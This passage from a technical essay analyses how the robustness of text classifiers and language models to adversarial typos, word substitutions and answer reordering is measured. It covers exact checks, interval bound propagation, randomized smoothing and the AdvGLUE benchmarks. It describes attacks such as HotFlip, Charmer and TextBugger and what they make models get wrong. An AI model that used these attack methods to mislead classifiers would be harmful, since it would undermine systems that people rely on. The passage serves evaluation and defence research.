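Measurements on other models show how much the gap can vary. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, kept the perturbation sets small enough to check every version without an encoding. They call the result exhaustive accuracy, another name for robust accuracy. In one experiment on SST-2, the attacker could insert one letter and replace one letter per sentence, using only neighbouring keys on the keyboard. The classifiers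 were small networks that read text letter by letter, and the attack was HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose its changes.

| Training | Unmodified | Under HotFlip | Every version checked | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.0% | 51.0% | 24.4% | 26.6 |
| With random typos | 74.5% | 57.0% | 33.8% | 23.2 |
| With HotFlip's typos | 76.1% | 70.4% | 33.4% | 37.0 |
| A3T | 71.6% | 65.0% | 55.2% | 9.8 |

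A3T is the researchers' own training method, which combines a search for harmful changes with interval bounds. Training on HotFlip's typos beats A3T by 5.4 points when robustness is measured with HotFlip alone, but trails it by 21.8 points under the exact check. Training on HotFlip's typos mostly taught the model to resist HotFlip, and under the exact check the model was no more robust than one trained on random typos.

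The gap can also be very small. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, checked every insertion, deletion or replacement of a single character on small networks of a similar kind. One of their SST-2 models scored 69.95% on unmodified text, 48.81% under an attack called Charmer, and 48.78% when they tested every version. Charmer tries every possible character at the 20 most promising positions, so when only one edit is allowed, it misses few of the changes that would fool the model.

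These gaps of 0.03, 2.1 and 37.0 points come from different models, attacks and perturbation sets, so we cannot infer from them how far the typo corrector's robust accuracy is below 35.3%.

### Is the loss of standard accuracy necessary?

Some loss of standard accuracy is hard to avoid with encodings, since the table discards information. Once "abet" and "about" share an encoding, BERT can't distinguish between them, even in text without typos. Jones and colleagues note that defences in other fields also reduce standard accuracy, and suggest that an encoding that used context might lose less.

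Zhang and colleagues found that the loss of standard accuracy can be close to zero. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted into four topics, ordinary training gave a standard accuracy of 87.5% and an exact robust accuracy of 59.0% against inserted and replaced letters. One version of A3T reached a standard accuracy of 87.9% and an exact robust accuracy of 86.5%. But the attacker could change only the first 30 characters of an article, and the rest usually contains plenty of clues. On SST-2, where the texts are short and the attacker could change any part, the same method lowered standard accuracy by 5.4 points.

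### A classifier that always gives the same answer

A classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust but useless. Typos never change its answer, so its standard, attack and robust accuracies all equal the share of examples with that label. Choosing the most common label gives the highest accuracy possible without reading the text.

*Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) lists the share of examples in each class for the GLUE development sets. For MRPC, where Jones and colleagues used the test set, ACL's *Paraphrase Identification (State of the art)* reports that 1,147 of 1,725 pairs are paraphrases. The SST-2 share below comes from the development set, although the two systems' scores come from the test set. The MNLI share covers one half of the MNLI development set.

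| Task | Always the commonest label | Typo corrector under attack | Agglomerative clusters, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.9% | 53.2% | 80.7% |
| MRPC | 66.5% | 30.1% | 80.9% |
| QQP | 63.2% | 52.0% | 81.4% |
| MNLI | 35.5% | 23.0% | 62.8% |
| QNLI | 50.5% | 32.3% | 71.9% |
| RTE | 52.7% | 21.3% | 49.8% |
| Average | 53.2% | 35.3% | 71.3% |

On average, the agglomerative system beats the constant answer by about 18 points, which is substantial but much smaller than its lead over ordinary BERT. Its scores on SST-2 (80.7%) and MRPC (80.9%) are nearly the same, but it beats the constant answer by about 30 points on SST-2 and only 14 on MRPC.

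On RTE, the constant answer gets 146 of the 277 examples right, while the agglomerative system gets 138 right under every permitted typo. A difference of eight examples is too small to show that the constant answer is better, but there is no evidence here that the encodings provide useful robustness on RTE. Even on unmodified text, the agglomerative system is only 6.5 points above the constant answer. The connected components system matches the constant answer's 52.7% on unmodified text, but it isn't simply giving one label, because its accuracy falls to 46.6% when typos are allowed.

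The typo corrector scores below the constant answer on five of the six tasks, and its true robust accuracy may be even lower. Ordinary BERT scores far below the constant answer on all six. Their standard accuracies show that both models have learned something about the tasks, but an attacker can make them wrong more often than a classifier that ignores the text.

Random guessing is a poor baseline for robust accuracy, because the chance of guessing correctly on every version of an input falls as the number of versions grows. A classifier that guessed independently on each of the six versions of "the movie was fine" would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting them all right. A classifier that always gives the most common label gets all six right whenever that label is correct.

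Training for robustness can accidentally produce a nearly constant classifier. Abad Rocamora and colleagues penalised a network during training for sensitivity to changes in the text. With a strong penalty, it scored 56.2% on unmodified SST-2 sentences, and a proof method certified 55.7%. The researchers recognised that this was close to a constant classifier, which would have scored 55.7% on the same data. Their own training method gave a standard accuracy of 62.8% but a certified accuracy of only 7.3%. Ranking the two networks by certified accuracy alone would therefore favour the nearly constant one.

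### Exact checks without encodings

Without encodings, the number of versions soon becomes too large to check exactly. In the single-edit experiments of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, an SST-2 sentence had up to 33,742 versions and an AG News article up to 85,686. Checking every version with their small networks took an average of 2 to 4 seconds per SST-2 sentence and 15 to 29 seconds per article. With two edits allowed, the check was too slow to finish. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a 300-character text has more than 20 billion versions if an attacker may delete four characters and replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard.

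Checking every allowed change is still feasible for BERT when only one character edit is allowed. While choosing settings for the Charmer attack, *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* tested every position in SST-2 sentences on a fine-tuned BERT, which amounts to an exact check for one edit. Testing more than 20 positions per sentence increased the success rate only slightly. In a separate experiment with one edit, Charmer turned 64.02% of BERT's correct answers into wrong ones, reducing its accuracy from 92.4% to about 33%, which is lower than the accuracy of always giving the same answer on SST-2.

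As of December 2026, no one appears to have published exact robust accuracy for a current large language model on a GLUE task with typos in every word. The closest work reorders the options in multiple-choice questions. Four options have only 24 possible orders, so a program can try them all.

*Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model With Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* (2023) found that choosing the worst order of the answer options pushed most of the language models it tested below chance, even when a question had only two options. Comparing these results with 50% chance makes them look slightly worse than they are, because someone guessing independently each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. Always picking the first option also loses its advantage in this setting and scores 0%, because some order always puts a wrong option first.

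Newer studies of option order use different measures. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) proposes one called "worst accuracy" for answers to reordered questions. *Bits or permutations* (2026), a study of small language models that run on a user's own computer, tests eight orders of each four-option question. It reports the average accuracy over the eight orders and how often the answer changes between them. A model can give the same wrong answer in every order, so a low rate of change does not imply high robust accuracy. The share of questions that a model gets right in all eight orders would be an upper bound on its robust accuracy over all 24 possible orders.

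## Certified accuracy: proving a lower bound

The IMDB film reviews that Jia and colleagues used have too many permitted versions to check one at a time. But a program went through 1,000 reviews in about 5 seconds and proved that their best network was right on every version of 742 of them. The network may also be right on every version of some of the other 258, so its certified accuracy of 74.2% is a lower bound on its robust accuracy.

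### Interval bound propagation

The program used interval bound propagation (IBP), which does a network's arithmetic on ranges instead of single numbers. A network represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these through a series of layers to get a score for each label. IBP has three steps:

1. Take the vectors of a word and all its permitted replacements. For each position in the vector, note the lowest and highest number. These ranges form a box that contains all the vectors.
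2. For each layer in turn, calculate the lowest and highest value that each output could have if the inputs could be anywhere in the box. This gives the box for the next layer.
3. Certify the example if the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label.

Suppose the attacker can change only one word of a positive review, replacing "great" with "good" or "fine". Suppose also that each word's vector has two numbers, a and b. The first layer computes a + b and a − b. The positive score is a + b, and the negative score is a − b + 0.5.

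| | a | b | a + b | a − b | Positive score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| "good" | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| "fine" | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Box | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 3 to 5 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

The positive score is at least 3 everywhere in the box and the negative score is at most 2.5, so the review is certified.

Now suppose the negative score is a − b plus 1.5. Its range becomes 1.5 to 3.5, which overlaps with the positive range, so the proof fails. The model is still right on all three words, with positive scores of 4, 4 and 3 against negative scores of 3.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The proof fails because it compares the positive score of "fine" with the negative score of "great", and no single word has both.

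If the attacker can change several words, each gets its own box, and one calculation covers every combination. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by a table of weights W and adds constants k, the rule is short. Write c for the centre of the box and r for half its width in each direction:

$$c'=Wc+k,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |W| is W without its minus signs. In the example, the centre moves from (2.5, 1.5) to (4, 1), and both half-widths grow from 0.5 to 1. Jia and colleagues added rules for two operations that are common in text networks. For the product of two ranges, multiply the endpoints in all four ways and keep the lowest and highest results. For a softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1, a word's share is highest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible.

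### Why the boxes grow too loose for BERT

Each layer can add impossible combinations of values to the box, and the next layer's box is computed from all of them. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example in which the box grows even though the true values shrink. Each step turns (a, b) into (0.6a + 0.6b, 0.6b − 0.6a), which rotates every point by 45 degrees and brings it 15% closer to zero. The new box must contain the rotated old box but keep its sides parallel to the axes, so it is 1.2 times as wide. After 12 steps, as many as standard BERT has layers, the true range has shrunk to 14% of its original width while the box has grown to 8.9 times its original width, which makes the box 64 times too wide.

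BERT also relies on attention, which multiplies numbers computed from one word by numbers computed from others. If an attacker can change any word, both factors are known only as ranges, so the bounds on their product are even looser. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) note in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* that the bounds can loosen exponentially with depth, and that IBP is therefore poorly suited to Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT.

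One tighter method, CROWN, replaces the intermediate boxes with linear formulas that track how values vary together. On small recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, Xie and Alanwar found that CROWN gave useful bounds where the boxes did not, but each bound took 160 to 181 seconds to compute.

The more common remedy is to train the network so that its boxes stay narrow. Training normally minimises a loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low score. IBP training minimises a mixture:

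$$(1-\kappa)\times\text{loss on the original text}+\kappa\times\text{highest possible loss in the box}$$

with κ between 0 and 1. Jia and colleagues started with small boxes and enlarged them during training; using full-size boxes from the start cost 5 points of certified accuracy. They also let the network learn to rearrange its word vectors before drawing the boxes. Without this, they could not certify more than 52.2% of their development examples.

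Xie and Alanwar measured how much IBP training tightens the bound. For very small changes to the input, they compared how far IBP allows the correct label's lead to fall with how far it would fall given the network's true sensitivity. In normally trained networks with only two layers, IBP overstated the drop by a factor of 508 to 178,000. After IBP training, the factor was 1.65 to 2.01.

### Results on IMDB, SNLI and SST-2 in 2019

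Jia and colleagues tested word substitutions on IMDB and on the entailment dataset SNLI. Neither is a GLUE task, but they resemble SST-2 and MNLI. The table gives results for a convolutional network, which processes short runs of neighbouring words, and for a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. The attack used a genetic search.

| Dataset and model | Training | Under attack (upper bound) | Certified (lower bound) |
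|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, convolutional | With random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, convolutional | IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI, bag of words | Ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, bag of words | With random substitutions | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| SNLI, bag of words | IBP | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The IBP-trained network's robust accuracy on the 1,000 IMDB reviews must be between 74.2% and 75.0%, which is nearly an exact figure. Certifying it was also quick compared with the genetic search, which took over 3 hours on the same reviews. However, IBP training lowered standard accuracy from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI.

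*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) trains small convolutional networks to resist up to three changed characters or words. It uses the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of GLUE's SST-2, and AG News, which is not in GLUE. An ordinary box of interval bounds fits the three-change limit badly because it would include sentences with every character changed.

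They solved this by listing all the sentences with one change and moving each one's vector three times as far from the original sentence's vector. They ran these vectors through the first layer and recorded the range of each output. This range covers every sentence with up to three changes, because the vector for a sentence with three changes is the average of the three tripled vectors. From the second layer on, they used ordinary IBP.

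An attacker who may replace up to three characters with those on neighbouring keys can choose from 2,951 versions of the sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." An exact check runs the model on all of them, whereas IBP takes about as much computation as running it twice. Huang and colleagues report that IBP training greatly improved certified accuracy with little change in standard accuracy. But their shallow networks were comparable to earlier models that scored about 85% on the Treebank, well below the 93.8% that BERT scored on SST-2 in Jones and colleagues' study.

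### A Mamba model with a range of 0% to 50%

IBP can still fail to certify anything on networks trained in the ordinary way. Xie and Alanwar applied it to several small networks trained on IMDB, including a Mamba model, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. The networks that read whole words scored between 86% and 91% on unmodified reviews. When each word had up to eight permitted replacements, IBP certified none of the reviews for any of these networks, while attacks reduced their accuracy to about 50%. Mamba's robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere between 0% and about 50%.

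IBP training narrowed the range, but not reliably. In a first round, the trained networks scored only 62% to 68% on unmodified text. With a better training schedule, a related type of network, minGRU, reached 83.7% and had certificates for about 75% of the reviews. All these networks had two layers and no pre-training, so the results do not show that the method would work on a model the size of BERT.

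### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem of depth by treating the model as a black box that takes in text and returns a label. It makes many copies of a sentence, hides random words in each, and runs the model on every copy. The label the model returns most often becomes the answer.

Suppose a sentence has 20 words, each copy leaves only 2 of them visible, and an attacker replaces 2 words. The visible words avoid both altered ones with probability

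$$\frac{\binom{18}{2}}{\binom{20}{2}}=\frac{153}{190}\approx0.805$$

In those cases, the copy is the same as it would have been without the attack, so the model's vote is the same too. The attack can change at most the remaining 19.5% of votes. If the correct label gets more than 69.5% of the votes on the original sentence (50% + 19.5%), it keeps its majority even if the attack changes every vote it can.

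In general, with n words of which s are visible, d altered words and a vote share of p, the condition is

$$p-\left(1-\frac{\binom{n-d}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}\right)>\frac12$$

The largest d that meets the condition is the certified radius. For 20 words with 2 visible, these are the shares required:

| Altered words | Vote share must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 0.784 |
| 4 | 0.868 |
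| 5 | 0.947 |
| 6 | impossible |

Certifying more changes requires hiding more words. If 10 of the 20 words are visible, a single altered word is visible half the time, and even a unanimous vote cannot certify the prediction. The model therefore has to classify each copy from less than half of the words, which is harder with a one-line film review than with a news article. On AG News, the masking method RanMASK was 96.2% accurate when it hid 40% of the words and 91.1% accurate when it hid 90%, according to *MaskPure* (2024), which introduced a related defence.

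### From a sample of votes to a proof

A 20-word input with 2 visible words has only 190 possible selections, so a program could try them all. A 40-word input with 8 visible words has about 77 million, so the program has to estimate the vote share from a random sample. The proof must then use a lower bound that the true share is very unlikely to fall below.

Suppose the program takes 1,000 samples and all of them vote for the correct label. The true share could still be slightly below 1. If it were q, the chance of 1,000 agreeing votes would be q^1000, and setting this equal to an error level of 0.001 gives

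$$q=0.001^{1/1000}\approx0.993$$

Even a unanimous sample proves only that the share is at least about 0.993. When the vote is split, the lower limit comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard formula for confidence limits on a proportion.

The number of samples matters most when a sentence's share of correct votes is close to the required share. If 720 of 1,000 samples vote for the correct label, the lower limit is about 0.674, which is too low to certify two altered words in the example. With 7,200 votes out of 10,000, the limit is about 0.706, which is high enough. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) says that tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input are usually required. Using 100,000 samples for each of SST-2's 1,821 test sentences would take about 182 million model runs.

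The error level applies to each sentence separately. At 0.001, up to about two of the 1,821 certificates could be false on average. At 0.05, up to about 91 could be false, or 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. The actual number should be lower, because a certificate can be false only if the true vote share is too low.

### The guarantee covers the vote, not the model

A smoothing certificate applies only to the voting classifier, not to the underlying model when it reads the whole sentence. A company that certifies a smoothed version of BERT but deploys ordinary BERT therefore has no certificate for its system. To get the certified behaviour, it would have to collect many votes for every answer, and because the votes are random, a close vote could still give the wrong answer on a second run. Certified accuracy should also be compared with the standard accuracy of the voting classifier.

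The same is true when smoothing and IBP are combined, as Zhao and colleagues did. They used IBP only on a shallow first part of the network, to limit how far word substitutions could move its output. They then added random noise to this output and let a deeper network vote on the noisy copies. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the leading label has a share p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the vote stays the same for any movement up to

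$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. An example is certified if the IBP limit is no larger than R and the leading label is correct. This gave a certified accuracy of 76.5% on IMDB, with boxes that never had to pass through the deep part of the network.

### Certification methods of 2025 and 2026

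Recent papers report higher figures, but several of these are not lower bounds.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a large language model, ChatGPT-3.5, on the GLUE task SST-2, with 1,000 altered copies per sentence and an error level of 0.05. The method first uses a language model to remove the less important words. It then hides some of the remaining words and fills the gaps with synonyms. The average certified radius was 1.58 words, compared with 1.24 for RanMASK and 1.38 for SelfDenoise.

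These radii are estimates. The method multiplies γ, a factor between 0 and 1, by the share of votes that an attack can change. With γ = 1, the condition is the same as the one for masking above. Wang and colleagues set γ equal to the vote share, assuming that whether an altered word is visible is roughly independent of the model's answer. But an attacker would choose the words that matter most to the answer, so the assumption is weakest under attack, when the guarantee is needed. In the 20-word example, this choice of γ lowers the required share for two altered words from 0.695 to 0.621, and there is no proof that a sentence with a share between those values is safe.

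The proof also requires a copy to stay the same when an attacker alters only the words hidden in it. CluCERT fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word, so altering that word can change the copy. The radius covers only the shortened sentence, but altering a word in the original could change which words the language model removes.

The formula for certified accuracy in *CluCERT* counts every example with a large enough radius and does not require a correct prediction. It excludes wrong answers only if the procedure tests the official label. The standard accuracy of 91.0% in the same paper comes from separate attack tests on another model, Vicuna, so it can't be compared with the radius of 1.58.

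RanMASK's published radii depend on the same kind of estimate, which *MaskPure* also uses. RanMASK's reported median radius on AG News is 1 even when it hides only 40% of the words. At that masking rate, a single altered word is visible 60% of the time, so the condition with γ = 1 could not certify any text.

Growth-bound methods limit how quickly a network's outputs can change. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, calculate a number M_ij for each output i and input j, such that changing the inputs by δ_j can change the output by at most

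$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

This bound is valid, and a similar bound for the whole network would certify an example if the correct label's lead were larger than any possible change. But the 84.3% that the paper calls "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB is the network's accuracy under one attack, PSO. Another attack, PWWS, reduced the same network's accuracy to 76.8%, so a valid certified accuracy covering both attacks could not exceed 76.8%.

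*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) adds a bound on how quickly the sensitivity itself can change, and reports 90.7% on questions from Yahoo! Answers, 23.4 points more than the earlier method. This is also accuracy under PSO, and it counts only questions that the network got right before the attack. The network's standard accuracy is 63.3%, so it gets 0.633 × 0.907, or 57.4%, of all questions right under attack. The earlier method's 67.3% seems to come from randomly chosen questions, including ones the network got wrong. If so, the new method's accuracy on all questions is about 10 points lower than the earlier method's.

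Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, do provide proofs. Their method randomly deletes tokens instead of hiding them, so it can cover inserted and deleted tokens as well as replaced ones. If the program deletes each token with probability 0.9, then d replaced tokens all disappear with probability 0.9^d, and with two labels the condition becomes

$$p-(1-0.9^d)>\frac12$$

A proved share of 0.993 is enough to certify a prediction against six replaced tokens. AdaptDel uses a higher deletion rate for longer texts, because they can lose more tokens and still be clear. This complicates the proof, since inserting or deleting a token changes the length and therefore the rate.

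The program uses 1,000 samples to choose the label and a separate 4,000 to measure that label's share, and wrong predictions get a radius of zero. With RoBERTa as the base model, the average radius was over 50% larger than with older methods, and standard accuracy fell by at most 2 points. Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of versions covered rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each further edit multiplies the number of versions by millions, so this increase probably amounts to four or five more edits. The edits are to tokens, and a single typo can change several tokens. None of the four datasets is a GLUE task.

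| Method | Base model and data | Permitted changes | Samples per text | Standard accuracy | Main figure | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CluCERT | ChatGPT-3.5, SST-2 | Replaced words, after shortening | 1,000 | Not given for this model | Average radius 1.58 | An estimate |
| Growth bounds (2025) | Recurrent network, IMDB | Replaced words | None | 89.6% | 84.3% | Accuracy under attack |
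| S-GBT | Convolutional network, Yahoo! Answers | Replaced words | None | 63.3% | 90.7% | Share of right answers that survive an attack |
| AdaptDel | RoBERTa, IMDB and three others | Inserted, deleted or replaced tokens | 1,000 + 4,000 | Within 2 points of older methods | Average radius over 50% larger | Proved, with stated confidence |

The table's only SST-2 figure is therefore not proved. Proved results on SST-2, such as those of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, are for much smaller networks.

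### What an uncertified example means

If a proof fails, the example's robustness is unknown. The model may be wrong on some version, or the boxes may be too loose, or the sample of votes may be too small. Only an actual error, on the original text or an altered version, shows that the model is not robust on that example. Running both an attack and a proof sorts the examples into three groups, as with these networks on IMDB:

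| Network and training | Proved robust | Error found | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IBP | 74.2% | 25.0% | 0.8% |
| Convolutional, random substitutions | 0.3% | 64.8% | 34.9% |
| Convolutional, ordinary | 0.1% | 92.1% | 7.8% |
| Mamba, ordinary | 0% | about 50% | about 50% |

Models with certified accuracy near zero can thus have very different robust accuracies. The failed proof hardly matters for the ordinary convolutional network, because the attack has already found an error on 92.1% of the reviews. For Mamba, half the reviews are undecided, so a stronger attack could find many more errors, or a tighter proof could certify many more reviews.

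The certified accuracies of the two convolutional networks trained without IBP, 0.3% and 0.1%, also don't show which is more robust, because both figures mainly reflect how loose the boxes are. But the IBP-trained network is at least 39.0 points ahead of both in robust accuracy, because its certified accuracy is 74.2% and neither of the others scored above 35.2% under attack.

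## Fixed adversarial test sets and current language models

Searching for errors in every new model is slow, so researchers often reuse altered sentences that caused errors in older models. The best-known collection for the GLUE tasks is AdvGLUE, which Wang, Xu and colleagues published in 2021. Testing a model on it takes one run per sentence, and every model is tested on the same sentences. However, the test may miss a new model's weaknesses because the sentences weren't chosen by searching for errors in that model.

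### Building AdvGLUE

Wang and colleagues started from GLUE's development sets, taking 1,000 examples from each of the larger tasks and all of SST-2 and RTE. They attacked three surrogate models: BERT, RoBERTa, and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. Five of the attacks change individual words, among them TextFooler, TextBugger (which makes typos) and BERT-ATTACK (which uses words that BERT predicts). Three others rewrite the whole sentence.

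An altered sentence that fooled the surrogate it was made for then had to pass four checks:

1. It also fools the other two surrogates.
2. No more than 15% of its words have changed. For rewritten sentences, the researchers used an automatic similarity score instead.
3. At least four out of five online workers agree on its label.
4. The workers' label is the same as the original one.

In one of the published examples, changing "bubble" to "bybble" in a favourable film review makes all three surrogates label it negative.

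The finished test set has 4,978 items, but the researchers considered about 35% of them valid without putting them through these checks. Of these, 1,013 contain an added distraction, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true". The other 747 come from people or hand-made templates, and include some from ANLI, a set of entailment questions written to fool models. The researchers keep the test set hidden, but published a separate set of 738 items.

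### The first scores

DeBERTa, the best model in 2021, averaged 92.67 on GLUE and 60.86 on AdvGLUE. BERT scored 85.76 and 33.68. These models are now mainly of historical interest, but their scores show how hard AdvGLUE results are to interpret.

DeBERTa's score of 60.86 is less impressive than it looks, because always giving the most common label would have scored higher on three of the five tasks: 58.5% against DeBERTa's 57.9% on SST-2, 59.3% against 57.9% on QNLI, and 70.4% against 60.4% on QQP. DeBERTa beat this baseline only on MNLI and RTE.

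BERT's very low score is partly due to how the researchers chose the items. To pass the first check, an item had to fool the BERT surrogate, so that surrogate would score 0% on every item that passed. Wang and colleagues also tested a different BERT, fine-tuned from another random starting point, and it got between 32% and 46% of the word-level items right, depending on the attack. A newly fine-tuned RoBERTa got between 50% and 60%. So a large share of the errors were specific to one copy of a model and didn't carry over even to a closely related model.

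### Are 90% of altered sentences invalid?

The abstract of the AdvGLUE paper states that around 90% of the generated examples change the original meaning or mislead human annotators, but the paper's own breakdown doesn't support this. According to its text, filters for poor transfer and heavy modification removed 60% to 80% of the examples before any person saw them. The detailed figures for the word-level attacks are 77% to 85%. The fact that an altered sentence fools BERT but not RoBERTa doesn't show whether its label is still correct.

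The first three columns of figures below are shares of all the word-level alterations that fooled the surrogate model they were made to attack. The last three show how often the workers rejected the alterations they saw.

| Task | Removed automatically | Rejected by workers | Kept | Workers' rejection rate, all five attacks | TextBugger (typos) | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.6% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 53% | 22% | 63% |
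| MNLI | 80.8% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 71% | 35% | 78% |
| RTE | 77.4% | 13.1% | 9.5% | 58% | 26% | 57% |
| QNLI | 82.1% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 70% | 54% | 75% |
| QQP | 84.7% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 68% | 45% | 71% |

Workers still rejected 53% to 71% of the altered sentences that reached them. But most of these were rejected because the workers disagreed with one another. They agreed on a different label for only 18% to 31% of the sentences they saw.

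Some unaltered sentences would fail the same test. On unaltered examples, individual workers matched the official label 89.2% of the time for SST-2 and 80.4% for MNLI. If a worker is right with probability p and the workers' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least four out of five are right is

$$5p^4(1-p)+p^5$$

An estimated 91% of ordinary SST-2 examples and 75% of ordinary MNLI pairs would be accepted, so about a quarter of the MNLI pairs would be rejected. The real rejection rate may be lower, because workers tend to make mistakes on the same hard examples.

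The transfer check probably also raises the rejection rate. If an alteration changes the right answer, every good model should change its answer too, and the scoring then counts each change as a successful attack. Invalid alterations are therefore more likely than valid ones to pass the check and reach the workers.

The typo column provides some of the human evidence about typos that was missing from the studies of word substitution. On SST-2, workers rejected 22% of the typo-altered sentences and settled on a different label for only 4%. TextBugger's typos differ slightly from those that Jones and colleagues allow, since it can also insert a space or replace a letter with a lookalike, such as "0" for "o". Still, this is decent evidence that most typos preserve the label of a film review. Rejection rates are much higher on QNLI and QQP, perhaps because a single misspelled name can matter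 more there.

### Why the score is neither an upper nor a lower bound

Suppose researchers attack 1,000 sentences and find changes that fool the surrogates on 300 of them. A new model gets all 1,000 original sentences right but fails on 120 of the 300 altered ones, so it scores 60% on the fixed set. Counting those 120 failures over all 1,000 sentences, its accuracy is 88%.

The new model's robust accuracy could be higher or lower than 60%:

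| What a complete check of the new model would find | Robust accuracy | Score on the fixed set |
|---|---|---|
| No further errors | 88% | 60% |
| Errors on 500 more sentences | 38% | 60% |

The 60% can underestimate robust accuracy on the 1,000 sentences because the 300 were unusually easy to attack. It can also overestimate it because nobody searched for changes that fool the new model in particular. If all the changes are permitted and preserve the right answer, the 88% is an upper bound on robust accuracy for the 1,000 sentences, while the 60% is an upper bound only for the 300. To get a bound for the whole task, an evaluator would also need the original sentences, including those on which the attacks failed.

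A fixed set also exaggerates the new model's lead over the surrogates. The surrogates score 0% on the 300 altered sentences and at most 70% on the full 1,000, so a 60-point gap on the fixed set could be only 18 points on the full set. It could also be larger than 18, because each surrogate failed on other alterations that didn't transfer.

Wang and colleagues discuss the concern that a model could top the leaderboard by making different errors from the surrogates. They reply that AdvGLUE transfers well, since ELECTRA, which was not a surrogate, scored lower on average than RoBERTa. The results by task make this less convincing. ELECTRA matched or beat RoBERTa on SST-2, QNLI and QQP. It fell behind only on MNLI and RTE, where it scored 14.6% and 23.0%, far below chance, after scoring over 90% on the unaltered versions. It may have had a serious weakness on altered entailment questions, but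 a fault in the test, such as mixed-up labels, can also produce such scores.

The human filter, by contrast, raises scores. Five workers rarely agree on an ambiguous sentence, so the filtered AdvGLUE items probably have cleaner labels than GLUE. A strong model that isn't misled by the alterations could score higher on AdvGLUE than on GLUE.

### AdvGLUE++

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, introduced a second set, AdvGLUE++. The researchers ran five word-level attacks on three small open language models (Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B). Because these models write text and lack BERT's output layer with one score per label, the attacks used the probability that the model would write each label after the prompt.

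| Test sentences | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.1% | 87.6% |
| AdvGLUE | 67.4% | 78.2% |
| AdvGLUE++, made with Alpaca | 49.2% | 55.6% |
| AdvGLUE++, made with Vicuna | 50.4% | 59.0% |
| AdvGLUE++, made with StableVicuna | 59.7% | 63.3% |

GPT-4 lost about 9 points of accuracy on AdvGLUE and 24 to 32 on AdvGLUE++. The baseline is accuracy on the unaltered sentences from which AdvGLUE was built, so it is only approximate for AdvGLUE++. DecodingTrust concludes that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 remain vulnerable to strong attacks.

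Wrong labels may explain much of the larger drop. The description of AdvGLUE++ mentions no human filtering like that used for AdvGLUE. The dataset relies on the attacks' own rules for preserving meaning, and Chiang and Lee found that such rules miss many bad replacements.

The results on QQP, the duplicate-question task, are the most suspicious. On the sentences made with Alpaca, GPT-4 scored 23.1% and GPT-3.5 scored 24.6%, although guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4 scored 92.2% on AdvGLUE's QQP items. Replacing one word in a question can easily stop it from being a duplicate, and the correct answer is then marked wrong. The two GPT models might instead share a weakness with Alpaca, which was trained on text from GPT-3.5.

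As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a human check of AdvGLUE++'s labels. *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to judge whether altered sentences are valid. This would be a cheap way to screen a large set, but people would still need to check a sample.

### Scores from 2026

In *aiXamine*, an August 2026 paper about a testing platform of the same name, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues tested 121 language models on 576 public AdvGLUE items and 38,054 AdvGLUE++ items. Each model answered each item once, with random sampling switched off.

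Several model names on the leaderboard are misleading. "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, "Gemini 3" is Gemini 3 Flash Preview, "Grok 4" is Grok 4 Fast and "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5. These are smaller or faster variants, so their scores don't measure the companies' strongest models. They were last tested in November and December 2025. The table uses the exact names, and its averages and margins are calculated from the published scores and the number of items.

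| Model, on AdvGLUE | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
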